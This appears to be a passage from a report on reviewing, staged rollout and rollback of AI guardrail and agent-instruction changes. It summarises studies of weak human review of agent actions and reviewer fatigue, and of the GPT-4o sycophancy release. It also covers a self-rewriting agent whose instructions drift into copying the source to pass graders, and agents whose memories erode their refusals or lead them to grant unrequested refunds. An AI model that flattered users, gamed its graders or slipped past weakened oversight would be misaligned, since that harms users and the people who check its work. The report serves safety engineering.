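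### How people review AI-written changes and agents' rules

Coding agents follow instruction files, which contain plain-language rules for working on a project. A change to one of these files is the closest published parallel to a change in a guardrail's policy. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 such changes on GitHub, where developers submit changes as pull requests for others to review.

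| What happened to the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective review by anyone but the author | 721 | 25.1% |
| Comments on other files only | 949 | 33.1% |
| Comments on the instruction file, none raising a real concern | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one real concern about the instruction file | 792 | 27.6% |

The sample excluded pull requests that only the author had commented on, so the share with a real review is probably even lower across GitHub. However, Yang and colleagues count one-word approvals as empty, even though the reviewer may have read the rule carefully and found nothing wrong. Such approvals made up 18.9% of human comments.

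About 69% of the changes were part of a larger pull request, which helps explain why so many reviewers commented only on the code. The shop should therefore submit each rule change for review separately, even if the same project also needs new software.

Human reviewers' most common concern was that something was missing, such as a prerequisite or an exception. This accounted for 24.6% of human comments but only 5.4% of comments by AI reviewers, which more often dealt with spelling and layout. The store-credit gap in version 14 is an omission of this kind.

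Yang and colleagues then gave three AI review tools the full project and checked how many of 1,912 valid concerns raised by people the tools would find. Each tool found between 1.3% and 3.9%, and together they found 6.9%. This measure is strict and one-sided, because the tools got no credit for real problems that people had overlooked. Newer models have also surpassed the ones these tools used. But authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, so most of these were not trivial.

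Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a human reviewer. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, which suggests that they don't neglect AI-written code in particular. But about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes.

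Neither study measures how many problems reviewers miss. For that, researchers have to know in advance where the problems are.

### Approval rates for agents' permission prompts

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, instead of relying on its automatic guardrail. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless or that they trust the agent. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may also keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work.

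Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic guardrail blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

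Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the drop, but unless the vendor randomized the position of the planted command, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The setting probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But even if the rate on real projects were three times as high, people would still miss about six dangerous commands in ten. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that did better.

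### What prompts can and can't show about policy review

The experiment is good evidence that people review poorly when they must judge many small actions with little information while doing other work. The refund shop would have that problem if it sent every doubtful refund to an employee for a quick yes or no.

The 13.6% figure does not estimate how often the policy's owner would catch a bad version of R4, because the owner makes a few such decisions a year, has an hour or two for each, and sees the consequences listed on a sheet. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of permission prompts. People may well look harder at larger decisions, but the 39% is not a catch rate, because they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

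Setting a policy in advance can work less well than deciding on each action separately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

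Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. The refund shop could have the same problem if it settles a difficult rule by escalating every case to an employee. Yan's participants wrote their rules from scratch, without test results or flipped cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have reviewed a tested change.

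Direct evidence about guardrail releases is missing. Pal and colleagues don't report how many policies Uber's reviewers have rejected or how many faulty ones they have approved.

### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a release that went wrong after people had reviewed it. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

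OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model update's sycophancy partly to user feedback. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

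The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that the ratings were the problem. The shop would make the same mistake if it used complaints both to loosen R4 and to judge the result.

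Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and the testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good metrics, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

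The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good.

That last commitment concerns the main weakness in the original process. OpenAI had consulted the expert testers, but it treated their doubts as one consideration among several and gave more weight to the numbers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this the biggest miss. Safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a tester can now stop a launch or only advise the person who decides.

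If every tester had a veto, vague unease could hold up good updates indefinitely, so a temporary pause is a reasonable compromise. In the refund shop, the owner can stop a release by withholding approval, but an employee who labels the flipped cases can only tell the owner that something looks odd. The shop could let any reviewer pause a release for two days while someone turns the worry into a test. Delaying the R4 fix that long would wrongly block about 166 more refunds. Anyone who overrules the objection after the pause should have to write down why.

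### The objection that human review does not scale

Companies will soon run thousands of agents, and security experts at the 2026 Black Hat conference argued for moving beyond human-in-the-loop controls, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) argues that human review becomes slow, expensive and inconsistent if people have to check every transcript, tool call and release candidate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

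More review can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires as the number of cases grows, and found that safety was highest when an intermediate share of cases went to the reviewer. Suppose the 100 riskiest cases in a day include 10 violations, and the next 400 include 5. A reviewer who reads only the first 100 and catches 80% of the violations finds 8. If reading all 500 cuts the catch rate to 20%, the reviewer finds only 3. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the review queue. Turan assumed the effect of fatigue rather than measuring it, so the best share for a real team is unknown.

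The objection is strong against reviewing single actions. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the shop's 200,000 weekly actions would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 people working full time. The objection is much weaker against reviewing policies, because one decision about R4 covers every later refund. Anthropic's experiment supports using software to check routine actions and having people review that software.

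*ProofAgent Harness* proposes that experts design the tests instead of reviewing each result. That saves time, and the shop already does some of it by setting pass marks in advance. But version 14 met every pass mark, and only someone who read its flipped cases could have found the store-credit problem.

Reviewing by risk also reduces the workload. The shop can let software handle small, reversible refunds and have people review actions such as disclosing an address. Even Anthropic, which promotes automatic approval, recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. How much review this avoids depends on how well the software can identify its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. People also disagree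 about what is risky. When Turan's reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was only κ = 0.52.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers usually cope by reading faster, and the approval log doesn't show this.

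### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Time per case and the share of refusals are easier to record, but neither shows whether the decisions were right.

Suppose an engineer adds 20 known violations to the 592 flipped cases for version 14, and the labellers catch 15. Their catch rate is 75%, but with only 20 planted cases, the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. The labellers also found 12 real violations. If they caught 75% of the real violations too, the week contained about 16. The loss in violations caught could then be as large as 1.2 points, and version 14 would no longer meet the 1-point margin.

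This calculation only works if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If all 20 were refunds of ten times the purchase price, the labellers would catch nearly all of them but might still miss violations involving store credit. It is better to plant violations that reviewers have missed in the past.

The owner's miss rate is harder to measure because the shop releases only a few versions a year. The shop could add mock candidates with known faults, such as a version that counts 300 days instead of 30. Even if the owner caught eight out of eight mock candidates, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The release program must block every mock candidate in case the owner approves one.

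### Reviewer hours for one week

The table shows the work for a week in which the shop tests one candidate, assuming that an ordinary label takes two minutes, a dispute takes ten, and about 3% of cases are disputed.

| Task | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a sample of blocked actions | 400 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Label a sample of allowed actions | 1,000 | 2 | 33.3 |
| Label the flipped cases, including 20 planted ones | 612 | 2 | 20.4 |
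| Label some of these cases a second time | 200 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Settle disputed labels | 60 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Read the review sheet and decide | 1 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 85.7 |

If nobody labels for more than four hours a day, the shop needs four labellers, each working about half time. In a week without a candidate, the total falls to about 58 hours.

The owner's decision takes 2 of the 86 hours, so automating the final approval would save little. Most of the time goes into finding out how often the guardrail is wrong, which the shop would need to know even if software approved every release. Reading the 500 allowed actions that the judge model did not flag takes almost 17 hours. Skipping this step would be the easiest way to save time, but the shop would lose its only check on the judge's misses.

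## Releasing a change in stages and reversing it

The owner has approved version 15, but the evidence for it comes from stored traces, so the shop releases it gradually. Version 15 first runs in shadow mode, then makes real decisions for a small share of customers, then for a larger share. Throughout, the shop keeps version 12 ready to take over again.

### One snapshot from approval to release

Uber's rollout follows the same order. According to Pal and colleagues, Uber first uses a new snapshot of an agent's lists to evaluate a sample of live traffic without affecting users. It then enforces the snapshot's decisions in a limited rollout before making it the active policy. The same snapshot goes through every stage, because editing it partway would put into production a policy that nobody had tested or approved. For the same reason, Lonkar argues that a candidate must not be able to change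 itself during a trial.

Because Uber distributes its policies as configuration, engineers can reverse a change just by restoring the previous snapshot. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Cisco, which keeps several versions of its guardrail deployed side by side. Nobody can alter a version after its release, so engineers who return to an earlier one know exactly what they are getting.

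A saved policy may not take effect immediately. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that applies a company's rules to its employees' use of AI models. Its servers check for new rules at intervals, and administrators can see both the saved version and the active one. If a server can't load an update, it keeps the last version that worked. The refund shop also needs to see both the saved and active versions during a rollback, because restoring version 12 in the registry doesn't help customers until every server has loaded it.

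### What shadow mode can show

Like the replay behind the owner's review sheet, shadow mode lists the actions on which the two versions disagree. It also tests whether the candidate works with live systems, which a replay can't do. For example, version 15 needs the date of the customer's first request. For the replay, the engineer could take that date from the stored conversation, but in production the guardrail has to look it up while the customer waits. If one lookup in a hundred fails, shadow mode will reveal the problem before it affects 2,000 actions a week.

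A shadow trial also shows how long the candidate takes. Uber wants 90% of its guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. In load tests on a single processor, 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds at up to 50 requests a second, but the slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. Running a second version on the same hardware doubles the number of calls, so a shadow trial could slow down the live guardrail. Evaluating only a sample, as Uber does, limits the extra load.

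In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what a shadow stage adds when a simulated robot gets new versions of its skills. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults detected before release, and shadow runs found the other 40%. One kind of fault, in which the robot kept retrying an action, appeared only in the shadow runs, under live timing. The 40% may not carry over to a refund guardrail, which is very different from a simulated robot, but the shop's date lookup could fail in a similar way.

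Shadow mode can't show how anyone would respond to the candidate's decisions, because nobody receives them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls shadow mode passive, in contrast to an active trial, where the candidate handles real traffic.

Agents, like customers, respond to blocks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a check on the actions of its coding agent, Codex. When the check denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty checks, Codex interrupts the task. A candidate that wrongly denied one harmless command might also deny the agent's next two attempts and end the task. In shadow mode, the denial would not be enforced, so the log would contain one disputed decision followed by a task that continued normally.

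### Enforcing the change for a few customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises companies to validate changes to agents offline and then roll them out gradually. In *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, it warns against letting agents modify themselves while they run, because the feedback behind such changes is noisy and a bad automatic update reaches the entire production fleet. AWS gives no measurements, but a gradual rollout would limit the harm at the shop. A faulty version that missed every violation would let through 100 a week at 5% of traffic, compared with 2,000 at full traffic.

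The shop should assign each customer to one version. If it assigned each action at random, a customer whose refund failed could try again until the request reached the more lenient version. The shop should also compare the two groups over the same days, because a wave of fraud would then increase the misses in both.

Small trials are poor at detecting a rise in false allows. At 5% of traffic, the agent proposes 10,000 actions a week under the new version, about 100 of them violations. The guardrail lets through about 5 of these at its usual 5% miss rate, or about 10 if the new version misses twice as many. At the old rate, 10 or more would occur by chance in about 3% of weeks, so 10 is a reasonable alarm threshold. But a version with double the miss rate has only a 54% chance of reaching that threshold in a given week.

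Even that figure depends on finding every miss, and people would need more than 300 hours to read the about 9,800 actions the guardrail allows. If the shop relies on reports, and one miss in five gets reported, it will see about one miss a week at the old rate and two at the doubled rate.

For each trial in the table, the alarm threshold is the lowest number of misses that no more than 5% of such trials would reach by chance if the miss rate were unchanged.

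| Trial | Misses found: old rate → doubled rate | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for one week, one miss in five reported | 1 → 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 5% for one week, every miss found | 5 → 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 5% for two weeks, every miss found | 10 → 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 5% for four weeks or 20% for one, every miss found | 20 → 40 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

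A larger share works as well as a longer trial because the result depends on how many violations the new version handles. The risk is also the same, since with the doubled miss rate, four weeks at 5% and one week at 20% would each let through 20 extra violations. But the old R4 would wrongly block about 2,200 refunds during the four-week trial and only about 460 during the one-week trial.

The rollout starts small because some faults are far worse than a doubled miss rate, and many of those show up quickly. At 5% of traffic, version 15 should block about one action an hour, while a bug that made it block everything would raise that to about 60.

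*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends trying a changed prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while monitoring response times, errors and user feedback. That is long enough to notice slow responses or a surge of errors. In the shop, though, even a trial on 10% of traffic for 48 hours would include only about 57 violations. Even if people found every missed violation, the trial would fail to reveal a doubled miss rate about two times in three.

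### Checking the results every day

An employee running a week-long trial will want to check the count of misses each morning. If the employee applies the 5% standard separately each day, the alarm goes off at 3 misses on the first day, 5 in total by the second, and so on up to 10 by the seventh. The chance of a false alarm during the week is then about 9%, three times the chance with a single check at the end. Daily checks over a longer trial would raise it further.

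Lonkar recommends a statistical method designed for repeated checks or a fixed operational limit. The shop can easily apply a fixed limit by stopping the trial if the week's running total reaches 10. The chance of a false alarm then stays at 3% however often anyone checks, because the total never goes down.

### Finding misses without waiting for reports

The shop can send known violations through test accounts with payments switched off. A guardrail with the old miss rate would let through about 15 of 300 violations, and one with double that rate would let through about 30. An alarm set at 23 misses would go off about 3% of the time if the rate hadn't changed, and would detect a doubled rate within hours more than 90% of the time. The planted cases cover only known tricks, and version 15 has already passed a similar test offline, so they mainly check that the production system behaves like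 the one the engineer tested.

To catch new tricks, the shop can reverse the roles and run version 12 in shadow mode on the customers whom version 15 now serves. People then read the actions that version 15 allowed and version 12 would have blocked. At 5% of traffic, these are about 29 legitimate refunds a week, plus 5 violations if the miss rate has doubled, and reading them takes little more than an hour. Version 15 allowed no new violations in the replay, so even two or three would be a warning. Customers who lie about when a parcel arrived would often be among these cases, because version 12 still counts from the date of purchase.

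The shop could also hold each of these refunds until an employee reviews it. Lonkar suggests human approval or shadow mode instead of ordinary live enforcement for agents that can modify records or trigger outside processes. About five refunds a day would wait, and almost no new violations would get through, but customers would experience a slower process than the one the shop plans to release.

### Anthropic's rollback in April 2026

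Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faulty changes to its coding agent. None affected its guardrail, but one was a two-sentence edit to the agent's instructions, much like the edits that Uber and the refund shop release. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Anthropic released the edit on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. Two models then scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the edit on 20 April.

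The company was running those tests because it was already investigating complaints, some of which predated the edit. In early March it had reduced how much the model reasons by default, and it reversed this after 34 days when users said they preferred the old setting. Later that month it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug, which remained for 15 days.

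Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The refund shop can avoid some of this confusion by releasing one change at a time and recording which version each customer has. Anthropic now plans to run broader tests on every edit to the agent's instructions, and to add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less capable.

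### When to stop and who decides

Lonkar recommends fixing the stop conditions before a trial and naming someone with the authority to stop it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers such as alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls. For version 15 at 5% of traffic, the shop might choose these:

| Signal | Expected | Stop at |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | None | One confirmed case |
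| Violations that version 12 would have blocked | None | Three confirmed cases |
| Blocks in one day | About 24 | 60 |
| Failed lookups of the request date | Under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 over a day |
| Arrival of new traces | Continuous | None for an hour during opening times |

AWS recommends monitoring the feedback system itself because it can fail silently. If traces stop reaching the analysts, a bad version will appear to make no mistakes.

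Software can stop the trial when a signal reaches its limit. The employee on call should also be able to stop it without asking anyone, and the policy's owner should decide whether to restart it. For each trial, Lonkar suggests recording the hashes of both versions, the start and end times, the amount of traffic, any alerts, the reason for any rollback and any repairs.

Version 15 is a small change to refunds that the shop can usually correct, so it can go out fairly quickly:

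| Stage | Length | Share of customers | Violations that version 15 decides on | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 2 days | None | None | Find failed lookups, delays and unexpected decisions |
| First enforcement | 2 days | 5% | About 29 | Find crashes and surges of blocks |
| Larger trial | 1 week | 20% | About 400 | Find extra false allows and changes in customers' behaviour |
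| Full release | Until the next version | All | 2,000 a week | Watch for slow evidence, such as disputed card payments |

These eleven days leave about 790 more legitimate refunds blocked than an immediate release would. A retrained model needs a longer trial because any of its decisions may have changed. Swanda and colleagues point out that collecting enough observations for such a model can take longer than engineers' normal release schedule allows.

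### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring version 12 affects only later decisions, so it doesn't undo refunds already paid or addresses already disclosed. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the trial, putting stricter controls on them, and preparing steps to compensate for actions that can't simply be reversed.

Some customers will be halfway through a refund when the shop rolls back. If the agent has asked the owner of a torn blanket for a photograph, version 12 may block the refund when the photograph arrives, because it counts the days until the agent proposes the payment. Unless these cases caused the rollback, the shop should honour what the agent told these customers.

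A rollback can also undo too much. If the employee on call blocked refunds to new cards on Friday and stored the block in the same file as the ordinary rules, restoring version 12 on Saturday would remove the block. Emergency blocks should therefore be in a separate file.

The old version may no longer work if a tool or data format has changed since its release. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts. The rate would have been about 58% without a pre-release check that the new version could be reversed, according to a calculation from the full system's logs. The shop should rehearse the rollback while only a few customers have the new version.

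Engineers sometimes repair the new version instead. DataRobot's *Agent Application Template Impacted After Moderations Library Upgrade* (2026) reports that an upgrade to its moderation software broke a template for building agents. The incident affected DataRobot's main managed cloud and its clouds for the EU and Japan. DataRobot released a new version of the template and closed the incident 74 minutes after announcing that it had identified a fix. Repairing the new version makes sense when the cause is clear and the repair is small. If the shop is losing money and doesn't know why, version 12 is the safer choice, because its faults are familiar and a hurried repair may add new ones.

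The agent's memories also remain after a rollback. A faulty version might have led the agent to save a note that store credit doesn't count as a refund, and the agent would keep using that note under version 12. The shop could restore a copy of the memory from before the release, but this would also delete useful notes saved since then. If each note includes the guardrail's version number, an employee can review only the notes from the trial.

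Mistakes that have entered a model's training data are the hardest to remove. If the shop retrained its fraud model each week and treated every undisputed refund as legitimate, the model could learn to accept refunds like those the faulty version wrongly allowed. Restoring the old rules would not change the model's weights, so the shop would have to retrain from an earlier version. To avoid this, it can keep all traces from a trial out of the training data until the trial ends and people have labelled the cases on which the two versions disagreed.

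## What happens when the loop changes behaviour without human review

The refund shop went through three candidate fixes for one rule, and each week of testing took about 86 hours of people's time. Each day of delay blocked about 83 more legitimate refunds. Software that found the fault, rewrote the rule and released it overnight would have spared most of those customers. Several published systems work this way, and researchers have started to measure what else changes when nobody checks the updates.

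### The case for updating automatically

In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot guardrail whose rules a language model writes and later revises without supervision. Writing the first set from 100 labelled conversations took 46 minutes and cost about $20. On 652 new conversations, the rules had an F1 score of 91%, compared with 87% for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and 66% for Meta's LlamaGuard.

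After deployment, the system revises its rules in four steps:

1. It runs each new conversation through its own rules and through one general safety rule. If only the general rule flags a conversation, the system treats it as a possible gap.
2. A language model plays the attacker and writes variations on each gap.
3. The system broadens rules that an attack got past, narrows rules that flagged harmless variations, and adds rules for new kinds of attack.
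4. It scores the old and new rules and restores the old ones if the new score is lower.

The researchers built the rules on conversations about social situations, then ran this procedure on 100 conversations about ethics. It found 8 gaps, wrote 24 test cases and made 5 updates, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. If half of the conversations were harmful, that increase means about seven fewer mistakes.

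The gain may not carry over to new conversations. The paper mentions a held-out check, but its published algorithm scores both versions on the same conversations that supplied the gaps. The last step also needs labels, which the benchmark included but live traffic would not. The loop's search for gaps would never have found the kettle error, because a general safety rule doesn't cover refund periods.

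### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025) shows OpenAI's customers how to automate the loop for an agent's instructions. The example agent summarises sections of a drug company's application to regulators. Four graders score each summary. One checks for the chemical names in the section, one checks that the length is near 100 words, one measures similarity to the source text, and a judge model rates the overall quality. A summary passes if it passes three of the four graders or if its average score is at least 0.85. After a failure, another model rewrites the agent's instructions, and the agent tries again, up to three times.

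The guide keeps several checks. It stores every version of the instructions so that engineers can go back to an earlier one, and it recommends alerting them when the retries run out. But after a third failure, the sample code writes another version and uses it on the next section without testing it. Its rollback function also deletes all later versions, so an engineer who used it would lose the record of what went wrong.

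In the sample run, the instructions were revised five times in five sections. The original told the agent to produce a summary. Version 5 tells it not to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and requires output identical to the source in content and structure. Copying the source scores well on three of the graders, and only the length check penalizes it. People are partly at fault, because the fixed instructions they gave the rewriting model called for summaries "without paraphrasing or omission".

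Anyone who read version 5 would have noticed that it forbids the agent to do its job, but the scores don't show this. The original instructions averaged 0.805 on the only section they handled and failed it, while version 5 averaged 0.802 over three sections and passed them all. The comparison is rough because the sections differed, but it gives no evidence of improvement. Kwatra and colleagues recommend that, in real use, a person approve new instructions.

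### Why a self-updating agent is different from an updated guardrail

Lattice revises a guardrail, while OpenAI's example revises the agent. The next two studies also concern agents that update themselves. They measure whether an agent with no separate guardrail refuses harmful requests, so they don't show how much harm would get past a guardrail.

A guardrail that stays the same would still limit the damage. Suppose the refund agent learned something that led it to propose 4,000 violations a week instead of 2,000. A guardrail that missed 5% of them would let through 200 instead of 100. Its false-allow rate wouldn't change, so a shop that watched only that rate wouldn't notice the increase.

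A guardrail that learns, through a memory like LiSA's or through retraining, could fail in the same ways as these agents, though neither study tested one.

### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of self-update in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, starting with training. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, had set themselves coding problems and learned from their own solutions. A version of Llama 3.1 70B had trained on planning tasks invented by a language model. All five gave fewer safe answers after training. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the smaller models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

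A sixth model, an agent that operates a computer, trained on tasks chosen from its own recent failures. Afterwards it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had avoided.

Shao and colleagues saw safety fall even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so screening training data for harmful content is not enough to prevent such damage.

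Memory made a coding agent much less likely to refuse malicious requests, without any change to its weights. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and saved the strategies that worked. It then received 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 without the saved strategies and 87 with them. The number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33.

Another memory experiment closely resembles the refund shop. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. A service agent might see that customers who got refunds had left high ratings, and then offer a refund nobody had asked for. None of the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company without a history, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more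 than 60% of cases when given one. Since the researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, the results show how easily a misleading history sways a model, not how often real histories are misleading.

In another test, a simulated service agent built up its own history over 100 conversations and was given ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the sixtieth conversation and then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. One such event was enough to cause the change, so a shop watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning.

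For tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool in the first task of each pair and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, because of a flaw in the tool or in how they used it. The researchers didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so the figure doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse. Agents were also poor at vetting other people's code. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of 371 samples of public software with malicious code added.

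The last experiment used software that searches for a better workflow, meaning the order in which an agent drafts, checks and combines its answers. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, the best workflow produced three answers and picked one. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code is often the most dangerous.

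The table gives the results that have both a starting point and a test of a remedy.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| History of actions and ratings | Cases where the agent acted against the user or company | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

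For memory, the remedy was a one-sentence instruction to treat past cases as references and decide independently. For the workflow, it was an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer. Neither restored the agent's original level of safety. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Asking agents to assess outside code before using it worked best. The strongest model's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69%, but it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples.

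### Learning only from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience, rather than from mistakes such as a bad refund.

The study covered seven models and two kinds of memory, and the models' weights never changed. One kind of memory holds routines extracted in advance from a fixed set of tasks, then stays frozen. The other, ReasoningBank, keeps growing as the agent works. For the frozen memory, agents learned from 812 tasks on realistic websites or 269 household tasks in a simulator. They then received harmful requests from separate test sets. The table shows the share of these requests that succeeded before and after the agents got the frozen memory.

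| Model | 100 browser requests | 657 other web requests | 269 household requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
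| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude's rise on browser requests, for example, amounts to six requests. But all 21 comparisons went the same way, which would rarely happen by chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be more or less susceptible.

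With ReasoningBank, the success rate rose early and stayed above its starting level. In the longest run, which had more than 800 tasks, it rose from about 52% to over 55%.

### Why experience makes agents less cautious

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the memories. From harmless tasks, an agent learns how to finish things but little about when to stop. In one of their example prompts, the agent receives a note advising it to locate an object before using it, along with a request to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on. The advice is sensible, but it also helps the agent carry out the request.

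The content of the memories matters more than their length. To test whether longer prompts distract the model from its safety training, the researchers replaced the memories with equally long additions to the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate on harmful browser requests was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the longer instructions. The test is slightly biased towards finding that content matters more, because the added text included clarifications and constraints that may have made some agents more careful. Claude's success rate on household requests fell from 30.1% to 26.8% with the longer instructions.

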